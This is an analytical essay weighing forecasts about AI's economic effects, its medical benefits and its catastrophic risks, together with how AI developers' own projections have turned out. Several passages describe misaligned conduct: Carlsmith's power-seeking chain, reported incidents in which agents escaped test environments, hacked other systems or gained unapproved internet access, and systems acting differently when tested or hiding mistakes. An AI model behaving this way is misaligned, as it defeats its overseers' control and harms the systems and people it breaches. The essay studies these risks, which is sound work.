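The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates the invention of new methods from innovation (turning methods into products), adoption (people and firms deciding to use them) and diffusion through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a jump in what models can do does not produce an equal rise in economic output.

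Electricity is the standard precedent. Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and did not reach about half until around 1920. The economic historian Paul David explained that the gains took so long because factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the same shafts and belts. Productivity rose strongly only after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in new single-story buildings. A forecaster can ask whether the same mechanism applies to AI, since firms that add a chatbot to an unchanged routine somewhat resemble the factories that changed only their power source.

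Krugman thinks electrification is a good choice of precedent but would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without any radically new technology, and the computer-driven productivity boom of the 1990s, which ended disappointingly early. Large gains will come late if AI follows electricity, but smaller ones may come sooner and fade if it follows computers. Coyle (2024), in *History suggests AI may not boost short medium term growth*, draws the more cautious lesson that new technology rarely raises living standards immediately and often causes profound disruption.

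Critics doubt that slow adoption makes AI a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor wrongly infer "this is continuous with past technologies" from "impacts arrive gradually", because a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. Others expect AI itself to remove the barriers to its adoption, which electric motors could not do when factories had to be redesigned to use them. Sarma and colleagues describe the argument that highly capable systems could adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own deployment.

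Narayanan and Kapoor think the important barriers are laws, institutions and habits that a better model cannot change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they make the testable prediction that the world in 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025", and add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. They also write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's sympathy for their view. This is consistent with their thesis, which concerns adoption, but it means that the past year's rapid progress in mathematics and software is little evidence either way. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan has since limited the claim, writing that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance from AI that improves itself.

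AI can spread quickly but have little effect, partly because people may use it for only a small share of their work. Narayanan's World Bank conference slides, which share the title *AI as Normal Technology* with the essay, report that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. If AI made those hours 25% more productive, total output would rise by 0.1% to 0.9%. This estimate is nearer to Acemoglu's forecast than to the revolution that the number of users would suggest. It is an early estimate, and use has grown since.

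The productivity statistics have not settled the dispute either. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of the range for the past two years. That is close to the average since 1947, but better than the roughly 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, so whether AI appears to have had an effect depends on the baseline. Acemoglu's forecast amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which is too small to detect in statistics that often move by a full point. The effect Goldman forecast would be easy to detect, but in 2023 its economists did not expect measurable effects on US growth until 2027.

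Sarma and colleagues add that weak early figures are consistent with two opposite explanations. Integration may be slow, or firms may be at the bottom of a "J-curve", in which productivity stalls while they reorganize and then climbs. People who use the J-curve to defend a growth forecast should give a date for the climb, because otherwise no disappointing figure could count against the forecast.

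### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei predicts in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI will do in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would have done in 50 to 100. He lists the elimination of most cancers, prevention of Alzheimer's disease and a doubling of the human lifespan among the possible results.

Amodei estimates that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drive more than half of all progress in biology, though perhaps only one is made each year. He notes that the same few people often make several of them. He infers that talent limits the rate of discovery, so millions of AI systems more able than the best scientists could raise that rate tenfold or more. He does not expect a hundredfold increase, because cells and animals take time to grow and experiments depend on one another.

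Past drug trials are the obvious test of this optimism. The trade group BIO and its partners studied trials from 2011 to 2020 and found that 52.0% of drugs passed phase 1, which mainly checks safety. Of those, 28.9% passed phase 2, usually the first real test of whether a drug works, and 57.8% of the remainder passed the larger phase 3 trials. Regulators approved 90.6% of the drugs that companies then submitted. Multiplying these rates gives a drug a 7.9% chance of getting through all four stages. The drugs that succeeded took about ten and a half years.

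With trials of that length, a decade is barely long enough to approve what AI discovers in its first year. Amodei replies that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. The arithmetic supports this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect, and a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Covid vaccines went from a genetic sequence to authorization in less than a year because they worked very well and the disease was everywhere. But researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait years to see who becomes ill, however good the drug is. They could measure an earlier sign instead, but they would risk repeating the mistake doctors made with the heart drugs in CAST.

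In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think people on both sides end their analysis too soon. One side assumes that superintelligence will cure nearly everything, and the other treats clinical trials as a decisive objection. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations. The base rate of 7.9% describes the present testing system, which governments can change.

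AI-designed drugs now have a short track record. In 2024 Jayatunga and colleagues counted 21 successes in 24 completed phase 1 trials and 4 successes in 10 completed phase 2 trials. If these drugs then did as well as others in the later stages, about 18% would reach the market, more than twice the usual share. But the phase 2 sample is far too small to rely on. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, a range that includes the ordinary 29%. The phase 1 result is firmer, but it mostly shows that AI helps chemists make safe molecules with good drug-like properties. A drug based on a wrong theory of the disease would fail later, in phase 2.

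Individual drugs have had mixed results in trials. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib in 71 patients with a fatal lung disease. AI had helped choose both the drug's target and its molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 milliliters more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 milliliters less. In December 2025 Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that came out of computer-aided design, had succeeded in two phase 3 trials, although an approved drug already acts on the same target. BenevolentAI's eczema drug failed in phase 2 in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain when longer treatment did not confirm the early signs of benefit. At the start of 2026, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

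This record supports the smaller claim that AI can help find good molecules sooner. Amodei's larger claim depends on a tenfold rise in major discoveries, so it should be judged by how many discoveries on the scale of CRISPR come from AI each year.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is the best-known step-by-step argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. It concerns systems that are very capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. Such a system might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, including one its developers gave it by mistake. Carlsmith estimated the probability that each of six steps would happen by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

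| Step | Probability | Chance of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
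| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The estimate multiplies the probabilities of six steps, so the earlier point about long chains applies to it as it would to a promise with six steps. Raising the third, fourth and fifth probabilities by 20 percentage points each would triple the original 5% to about 15%. Reviewers who used the same steps reached estimates from far below 1% to more than 75%.

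Still, the chain lets someone who thinks the total is too high say which probability they would lower. Few people now dispute the second step, since companies are spending heavily to build AI agents. The total depends mostly on the third and fifth steps.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that a single figure is a misleading summary of uncertainty about such chains when plausible values differ by factors of hundreds. His own best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 30%. The average is about 10%, although in two of the three cases the risk is 1% or less. Bates prefers to show the whole spread, and concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The spread is informative, but calculating the expected loss still requires the average, and the worst case accounts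 for nearly all of it.

### Whether such numbers are fit for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic of a probability estimate, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI.

Inductive estimates come from past cases. An insurer can predict car accidents from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by a fifth depending on the data. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried to use the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

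Deductive estimates come from a trusted theory, which is usually missing for events without precedent. Asteroid impacts are an exception. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how the frequency of impacts falls with their energy, and can extend that relationship to impacts large enough to ruin harvests worldwide. This works because the system is purely physical. AI's effects also depend on technological progress and government, and nobody has an equally reliable model of those.

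That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call feelings dressed up as numbers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Participants were paid to debate for months, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think a forecaster's track record can justify these numbers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Using the Brier score, they calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to tell which is better. This overstates the difficulty, because they have the two forecast different events, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, about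 80,000 events would be enough. About 800 of those would have a true probability below 1%, and about 4 of the 800 would happen, while the cautious forecaster would have predicted 8. Their conclusion still holds, because nobody has 800 resolved forecasts of rare disasters that resemble an AI takeover, and telling one in a million from one in ten thousand would take far more.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer the ones from the superforecasters. But the superforecasters have a weaker record on AI progress, which counts against that advice.

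One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary or that it would raise the risk, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor assert. They recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. A more general reply is that a government cannot avoid judging the risk by refusing to write down an estimate, because if it decides to do nothing, it is treating the risk as small.

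A second reader pointed out that forecasts of AI catastrophe also lack a baseline like the one astronomers have when they estimate the chance of an asteroid strike if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline because making a system do what its users want is part of building it. A 5% forecast could assume today's level of safety work, much more or much less, and each assumption has different implications for what to do next. A forecaster can fix this by giving two probabilities, one with a given policy and one without.

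### Whether past alarms were false

Some people reply that past panics about technology were wrong, without addressing the details of the argument. They seldom mention the promises that also failed. IMF (2025) gives a more balanced version, arguing that railroads, steam power and computers all raised hopes and fears as far-reaching as today's, so history should make us wary of extreme predictions of either kind.

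Estimating how often alarms are false requires a list of alarms. The European Environment Agency published two volumes of case studies, in 2001 and 2013, mostly about hazards such as leaded petrol where early warnings went unheeded. Critics complained that the first volume contained no false alarms. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples and received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they reported 88 alleged cases of needless regulation, of which they confirmed only four.

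A case qualified only if a government had acted against the suspected risk and scientists had since become highly confident, at 67% or more, that the risk was not real. About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, which damaged some high-altitude forests. The evidence was still unclear for another third. In most of the rest, nobody had regulated, critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or reducing one risk would have increased another.

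Four out of 88 does not amount to a 5% rate of false alarms. Most people would call the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism a false alarm, but the definition excludes it because no government restricted the vaccine, though vaccination rates in Britain fell. A critic writing for Cambridge Network also objects to the category of undecided cases. Scientists rarely prove that something is harmless, and when Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer. A review can therefore leave an alarm undecided for decades.

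Neither the 88 cases nor the main case studies are a sample of all the warnings that people gave, so neither can supply a base rate. Most of the 88 came from four works, largely by writers who wanted to show that the public or regulators overreact, so one would expect many false alarms. That so few held up as false alarms seriously weakens their argument. The agency's own editors chose the missed warnings in the main case studies to teach the harm that ignoring a warning can do.

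The four confirmed cases are also not very similar to AI. Two concerned natural diseases, one of corn and one of people. The other two concerned a warning label on saccharin and the US government's reluctance to allow food irradiation.

The swine flu scare of 1976 shows that a warning can be wrong even when it has precedents. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Officials knew that epidemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested another in about 1977, and that every new strain so far had caused a major epidemic. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people got the vaccine, some of them died or suffered because of it, and the epidemic never came. The officials' base rate was 100%, but it came from too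 few cases to rule out an exception.

Predictions about AI's social effects have a mixed record. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people expected AI to manipulate elections on a large scale, which had not happened by 2025, while harm from chatbots that flatter their users surprised most observers. They also describe Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions of how the technology would develop by 2026 as eerily accurate. But he mostly got the direction of its social effects wrong, as he has conceded.

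### How a warning acquires a record

When Carlsmith wrote in 2021, the third and fourth steps of his argument rested almost entirely on causal reasoning. Researchers could explain why an AI system might act against its developers' intentions, but they had few cases of a capable system doing so. Experiments and incidents have since begun to provide such cases.

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other computer systems, Reuters reported in December. In September, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The idea that an agent might leave the limits its developers set now has precedents.

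How much the incident raises the probability of a catastrophe depends on why it happened. An agent told to break into a practice server may not know where the exercise ends. In that case, the incident shows poor containment and a system that follows instructions too literally, which is dangerous but different from seeking power. Carlsmith's fourth step requires power-seeking that comes from flawed objectives and does vastly more damage, and his fifth step has no precedent.

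Judging the risk from an incident also requires knowing how many times it could have happened. Three escapes in a thousand attempts would justify much more concern than three in a hundred million runs, but outsiders usually learn only about the three escapes. Experiments make the rate easier to measure, because researchers can put a system in the same situation hundreds of times, change one thing, and count how often it disobeys. But the situation is artificial, and a system that recognizes a test may behave differently elsewhere.

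If developers reported every incident and its severity, forecasters could use the many small events to estimate how often larger ones will occur, as astronomers do with asteroids. This method assumes that the same process produces both. Heavier asteroids obey the same physics as lighter ones, but a much more capable AI system might hide its mistakes or act in ways its predecessors could not. The record would therefore be a good guide to accidents with systems like today's but a poor guide to the loss of control that Carlsmith describes.

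Claims about benefits build a track record in the same way as claims about risks. Each trial of an AI-designed drug is a small test of one step in Amodei's argument. The four successes in ten phase 2 trials, like the handful of incidents on the risk side, are evidence about an early step but provide little evidence about the final outcome.

### The same standard for promises and warnings

A person can make any of these claims look strong or weak by choosing which kind of evidence to demand.

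| Claim | Judged by past cases | Judged by its causal story |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | About 2% a year since 1947 | 20% a year or more |
| Rapid cures | 7.9% of drugs that enter trials succeed, after about ten years | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 |
| Catastrophe | No case in history | About 5% by 2070, on Carlsmith's first figures |

Two people with the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions about AI simply because they ask for precedents for different claims. Someone who wants precedents for catastrophe but accepts a plausible mechanism for cures will be an optimist, while someone who accepts Carlsmith's six-step argument for catastrophe but dismisses explosive growth because it has never happened will be a pessimist.

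Kapoor and colleagues observe that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share its chief executives' belief that superintelligence would sweep every obstacle aside. If regulation and slow institutions hold back AI's benefits, it is fair to ask whether they would hold back its dangers too. The answer can differ from claim to claim. Some dangers would be slowed, because a company cannot hand its operations to an AI system overnight, whatever the system's goals. But a new drug must be tested on thousands of patients and approved by a regulator, while an agent can break into a computer without anyone's permission. Bottlenecks can therefore delay the benefits more than the dangers.

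Narayanan and Kapoor examine why forecasters might overestimate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. They defend this asymmetry on the grounds that people use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom, and whoever wants such limits must justify them. This is a reasonable rule about who must justify a policy, but it does not make the high estimates less likely to be true. It should apply equally when someone uses promised benefits to justify a burden on others, such as a public subsidy or an exemption from safety rules.

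Their own work also treats the two kinds of claim differently, using electricity and other past technologies to predict slow adoption but accepting no reference class for extinction. They can defend this because the firms and governments that will adopt AI resemble those that adopted electricity, while nothing in the past resembles a superintelligence. For the same reason, though, the history of electricity is not evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

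Amodei gives causal stories for both his promises and his warnings, so he avoids the simplest kind of inconsistency, but Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* finds another in his January 2026 essay. To address the risk of losing control of AI, he wanted laws to start with transparency, so that evidence could accumulate before governments imposed stricter rules. Yet he also expected powerful AI within one or two years, which would leave little time to collect the evidence and pass the laws. He forecast powerful AI from a trend and a mechanism, but wanted a track record before acting on the danger. By November he was calling for mandatory risk assessments and for government power to block risky training.

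## How AI developers' own projections have turned out

In March 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of computer code within six months. People still disagree about whether this came true, even though the forecast included both a number and a deadline. Few developer projections (public statements by companies building AI, or by their leaders, about what AI will do and when) include both.

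### AI and 90% of the code

In a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He said programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, choose the overall design and judge whether it was secure. He did not say whose code he meant.

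The deadline passed in September 2025. A month later, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research charitably treated the forecast as a claim about Anthropic alone. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared codebase. Amodei had recently told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said it was true of many teams but not all.

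Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. According to a footnote, public estimates of 90% or more by Anthropic's leaders also count scripts and experimental code, and the 80% figure leaves out some of Claude's work.

Figures for other companies are lower. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports Google's numbers and a survey by the software company Sonar. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a survey by JetBrains, another software company.

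| Code counted | Date | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% (Redwood Research's estimate) |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% |
| New code at Google | Fall 2025 | 50% |
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| Code by people in Sonar's survey | 2025 | 42%, including code that AI only assisted with |
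| New code in JetBrains' survey | 2026 | 47% |

The forecast was wrong on every row for 2025. Redwood Research interpreted "three to six months" as implying a probability of about 65% that AI would reach 90% within six months. That gives a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

In October 2025, however, Amodei's 90% was about 40 percentage points too high for Anthropic, and a forecast of no change would have been slightly worse, at more than 45 points too low. By May 2026 his forecast was much more accurate than "no change". Some engineers had reached the level in his twelve-month forecast early. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding product, had not written any code himself for more than two months.

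AI's share of the code can be larger than its share of the work. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

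Outside the AI companies, the benefits seem smaller. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. AI tools made programmers more productive at coding, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output or employment. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. For example, if writing code takes 30% of an engineer's day, making it instant would raise output by at most 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43) unless other work also speeds up.

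InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. Programmers in METR's 2025 experiment greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, so some of this fall may have come from developers judging their time savings more realistically.

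### Other dated projections

The table compares this forecast with others by AI companies, their leaders and their employees. Several come from jessicata's yearly collection of graded AI predictions on the forum LessWrong. The outcomes are as of early December 2026.

| Link | Who and when | Projection | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Elon Musk, 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
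| Capability | Musk, 2025 | Superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met, with under four weeks left |
| Capability | Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic, 2025 | AI can work on its own "for full days (8 working hours)" | Mid-2026 | Right, on METR's measure |
| Capability | OpenAI, 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026, "more significant" ones from 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | Too cautious |
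| Capability | Sam Altman, September 2025 | Discoveries people cannot make alone become "very plausible" in "another couple of years" | About September 2027 | Probably too cautious |
| Capability | Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 | Open |
| Adoption | Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Partly right |
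| Adoption | Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong |
| Adoption | Mustafa Suleyman, February 2026 | White-collar tasks "fully automated" in 12 to 18 months | August 2027 | Open, but he has reworded it |
| Effect | Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2030 | Open |
| Effect | Altman, before May 2026 | More loss of entry-level jobs "by now" | None stated at the time | Withdrawn |

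Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, moved his predicted date back by a year when his first prediction failed. His 2025 definition was "smarter than any human at anything". The best models did not meet it in METR's November results, where they were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Schrittwieser's forecast followed METR's trend line. According to Anthropic, its best model could complete tasks that take people 12 hours, with a 50% success rate, by early 2026.

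Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his forecast about discoveries in an interview that Fortune reported. OpenAI's AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem came only a year later, in September 2026, and was a much bigger discovery than the "very small" one the company had expected for that year.

Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" in a submission to the White House, defining it as AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any computer interface that people use, can work through tasks lasting up to weeks, and can interface with the physical world. One reader of jessicata's list pointed out that this definition sounds like a promise of Nobel-level discoveries but covers only the tasks such people could do in hours, days or perhaps weeks. The best models now meet part of the definition. For example, they can do week-long software tasks.

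In the same month, at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave a later and wider range for a similar description of AI: two, three or "maybe four" years, with 70 or 80% confidence. By June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which means mid-2027 to mid-2028. If it arrives in late 2027, it will have missed the company's forecast but fallen within his own.

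In a blog post, Altman also forecast that agents might "materially change the output of companies". In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) found that 40% of survey respondents at large organizations were scaling up AI agents in 2026, compared with 27% in 2025. At smaller organizations the figure stayed at 22%. So some companies did adopt agents, but these figures do not show that agents changed what those companies produce.

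Developers both overestimated and underestimated AI's capabilities, but their clear errors about adoption and effects all came from expecting change too soon. This small selection cannot establish an accuracy rate, but Altman sees the same pattern in OpenAI's record. In *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026), Commonwealth Bank's account of an interview between Altman and the bank's chief executive, he describes OpenAI as "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". According to Carrier Management (2026), he was referring to predictions from around the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

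### The reversals of May 2026

In that interview, on May 26, Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about jobs, because he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar work by then. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back*, treats this as a retreat from Altman's warnings of June 2025. But Altman had said then that many jobs would go away and that people would always find new things to do, and he had given no number or date. In May 2026 he withdrew his view of how fast jobs would disappear, and added that what he had warned about might still happen.

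Altman also gave a rough test of the next forecast. When asked whether AI was raising companies' productivity and revenue, he said it would take a little longer, but that he would be "more concerned" if people were still asking in a year.

Amodei changed his tone three weeks before Altman did, stressing how much more productive people can become in the 10% of a job that AI leaves to them. Others call this the Jevons paradox, after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Lichtenberg (2026) presented Amodei's argument as a new narrative in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*.

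Amodei's May 2026 statement repeated part of an argument he had made in March 2025, two months before his warning to Axios. He had said then that AI would make programmers more productive as long as it left small parts of the work to them, but he expected it to take over those parts eventually. The May 2026 statement left out that expectation. He returned to it in his June essay, where he wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss.

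Anthropic was more cautious about numbers than its chief executive had been. In its economic policy framework from the same month, it wrote that AI might unavoidably displace some workers, "though we cannot say how much" (Anthropic, 2026).

Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, also changed his position in June. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that four months after predicting full automation of white-collar tasks, he said he expected AI to help people with their tasks rather than replace their jobs.

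### Jobs since ChatGPT

Amodei's "one to five years" began in May 2025, so the data can only show whether the labor market is moving toward what he described. There is little sign of this for workers as a whole. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found that unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among other workers. US unemployment was 4.2% in June, and McCrory did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). Rogelberg reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations or in how long people from jobs highly exposed to AI stay unemployed.

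Young workers may be an exception. McCrory noted that firms had hired fewer of them for highly exposed jobs over the past year, and Anthropic's policy framework cites two studies of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in such jobs. AI may not be the main cause, since conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen before ChatGPT came out, when interest rates were rising. However, Amodei expected firms to stop creating and refilling positions before they replaced existing staff, so his mechanism would also begin with weak hiring and no rise in unemployment.

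Technology companies cut more than 115,000 jobs in the first five months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and some of them cited AI. But the Chinese business report *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (Wallstreetcn, 2026) describes a study in which the financial software company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs compared AI spending with hiring at nearly 22,000 US firms. The firms that spent the most on AI, more than $30 per employee per month, increased their staff by 10.2%.

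That doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms have more money to spend on software. And $30 a month buys roughly one chatbot subscription, so even the heaviest spenders may not have automated much.

Wallstreetcn also reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI eliminated a net 16,000 US jobs a month over the previous year, mostly those of young and entry-level workers. At that rate, AI would add less than half a percentage point to unemployment by May 2030, assuming a labor force of about 170 million. For unemployment to reach 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, about 10 million more people would have to be out of work. That is an average of about 210,000 a month from June 2026, or 13 times Goldman's estimate. Amodei expects job losses to speed up this much because he thinks AI will improve fast enough to cause it.

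### What developers know and what they stand to gain

Developers are better placed than outsiders to forecast capability. They test models before releasing them, so a company's forecast for the next year partly describes systems it has already built. They also hold data that nobody else can see. For instance, Anthropic revealed in June 2026 that Claude's success rate on its engineers' most open-ended tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

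Developers have no such advantage in predicting how other firms will change their staffing, and generalizing from their own offices may even lead them astray. Anthropic's engineers have easy access to its newest tools, and Redwood Research suggests that some use AI as much as possible to learn about it and test the product. Anyone who generalizes from such a workplace will expect other firms to adopt AI faster than they do. Amodei could have made his error about code this way, without intending to mislead anyone.

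But developers also profit from being believed. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work implies enormous sales for the companies that provide it. According to Rogelberg, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing in May 2026 to go public at estimated valuations of $1 trillion each. Anthropic joined the Nasdaq on November 19, according to *The making of Anthropic*. The promoters of the railways Flyvbjerg studied had similar reasons to overpromise. In both cases, a wrong forecast does not by itself show whether the forecaster was honest.

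Self-interest can explain almost anything a chief executive says about jobs, because a frightening forecast advertises the product and a reassuring one calms voters and investors before a share offering. Wallstreetcn attributes executives' softer tone in 2026 partly to planned offerings and public hostility, and partly to jobs data that showed no disaster. Altman had reason to sound reassuring in May whether or not he had changed his mind, so his statement is weak evidence that he had. Self-interest explains Amodei's June essay less well, because he repeated an unpopular warning a few months before his company's shares went on sale.

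Developers' warnings about AI can help their business as well as harm it. A warning about jobs may anger the public, but employers also learn from it that the product could save them a great deal in wages. A warning about catastrophe may lead to regulation, but large companies can afford to comply more easily than small rivals can. These warnings therefore only partly count against the developer's own product, which is the reason some people find them especially credible. Courts reason similarly about a "statement against interest", since people rarely say things that harm them unless they believe them.

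The policies a developer asks for are better evidence of its sincerity. In the June essay, Amodei calls for independent testing of the most capable models, government power to block their release, and possibly taxes on "relevant companies" to support people who lose their income. These measures could cost Anthropic a lot, which suggests that he means what he says, but not that his dates are accurate.

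Some less dramatic statements are more clearly against the developer's interest. Anthropic published a lower figure for its code than its leaders had been quoting, and warned that its eightfold increase exaggerated the benefit. McCrory reported that the data did not show the damage his chief executive had predicted. These admissions make the product look less powerful, so a company has little reason to invent them.

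### The limits of scorecards

Any assessment of developers' track records depends on which statements are counted. The anonymous archive Boys Who Cried AI collects only claims that its compilers consider wrong, so it cannot show how often developers are right. It includes Altman's 2023 remark that jobs are "definitely going to go away, full stop" and cites his May 2026 admission as proof that he was mistaken. But the remark had no deadline, and he retracted only his expectation that the job losses would happen soon.

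Jessicata included successful predictions as well as failed ones, and found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated progress. She warns that this is partly a selection effect, because people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make notable short-term predictions.

Forecasts also change as other people repeat them. Axios reported Amodei's forecast that AI could wipe out half of all *entry-level* white-collar jobs. A year later, Rogelberg wrote that Amodei had claimed AI could eliminate 50% of white-collar jobs, and Mousicos wrote that Amodei had predicted it could wipe out all white-collar jobs. Scoring the last version would not test Amodei's accuracy, because he never made that forecast.

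Graders can disagree about what a forecast means even when they have its exact words. The Information took Amodei's forecast to cover all code everywhere and asked Claude to grade it. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI wrote only 20 to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's estimate is poor evidence, but this reading of "the code" is at least as natural as Redwood Research's. Jessicata also marked the forecast false, arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure.

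Repeating a forecast with the same time range can postpone its deadline indefinitely without anyone announcing a change. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Amodei had again predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be lost within one to five years. The five years end in May 2030 if counted from his first statement, or January 2031 if counted from the second.

Graders should also separate forecasts from goals, such as OpenAI's goals for automated research. A company that misses an ambitious goal has made a false prediction only if it also said it expected to succeed.

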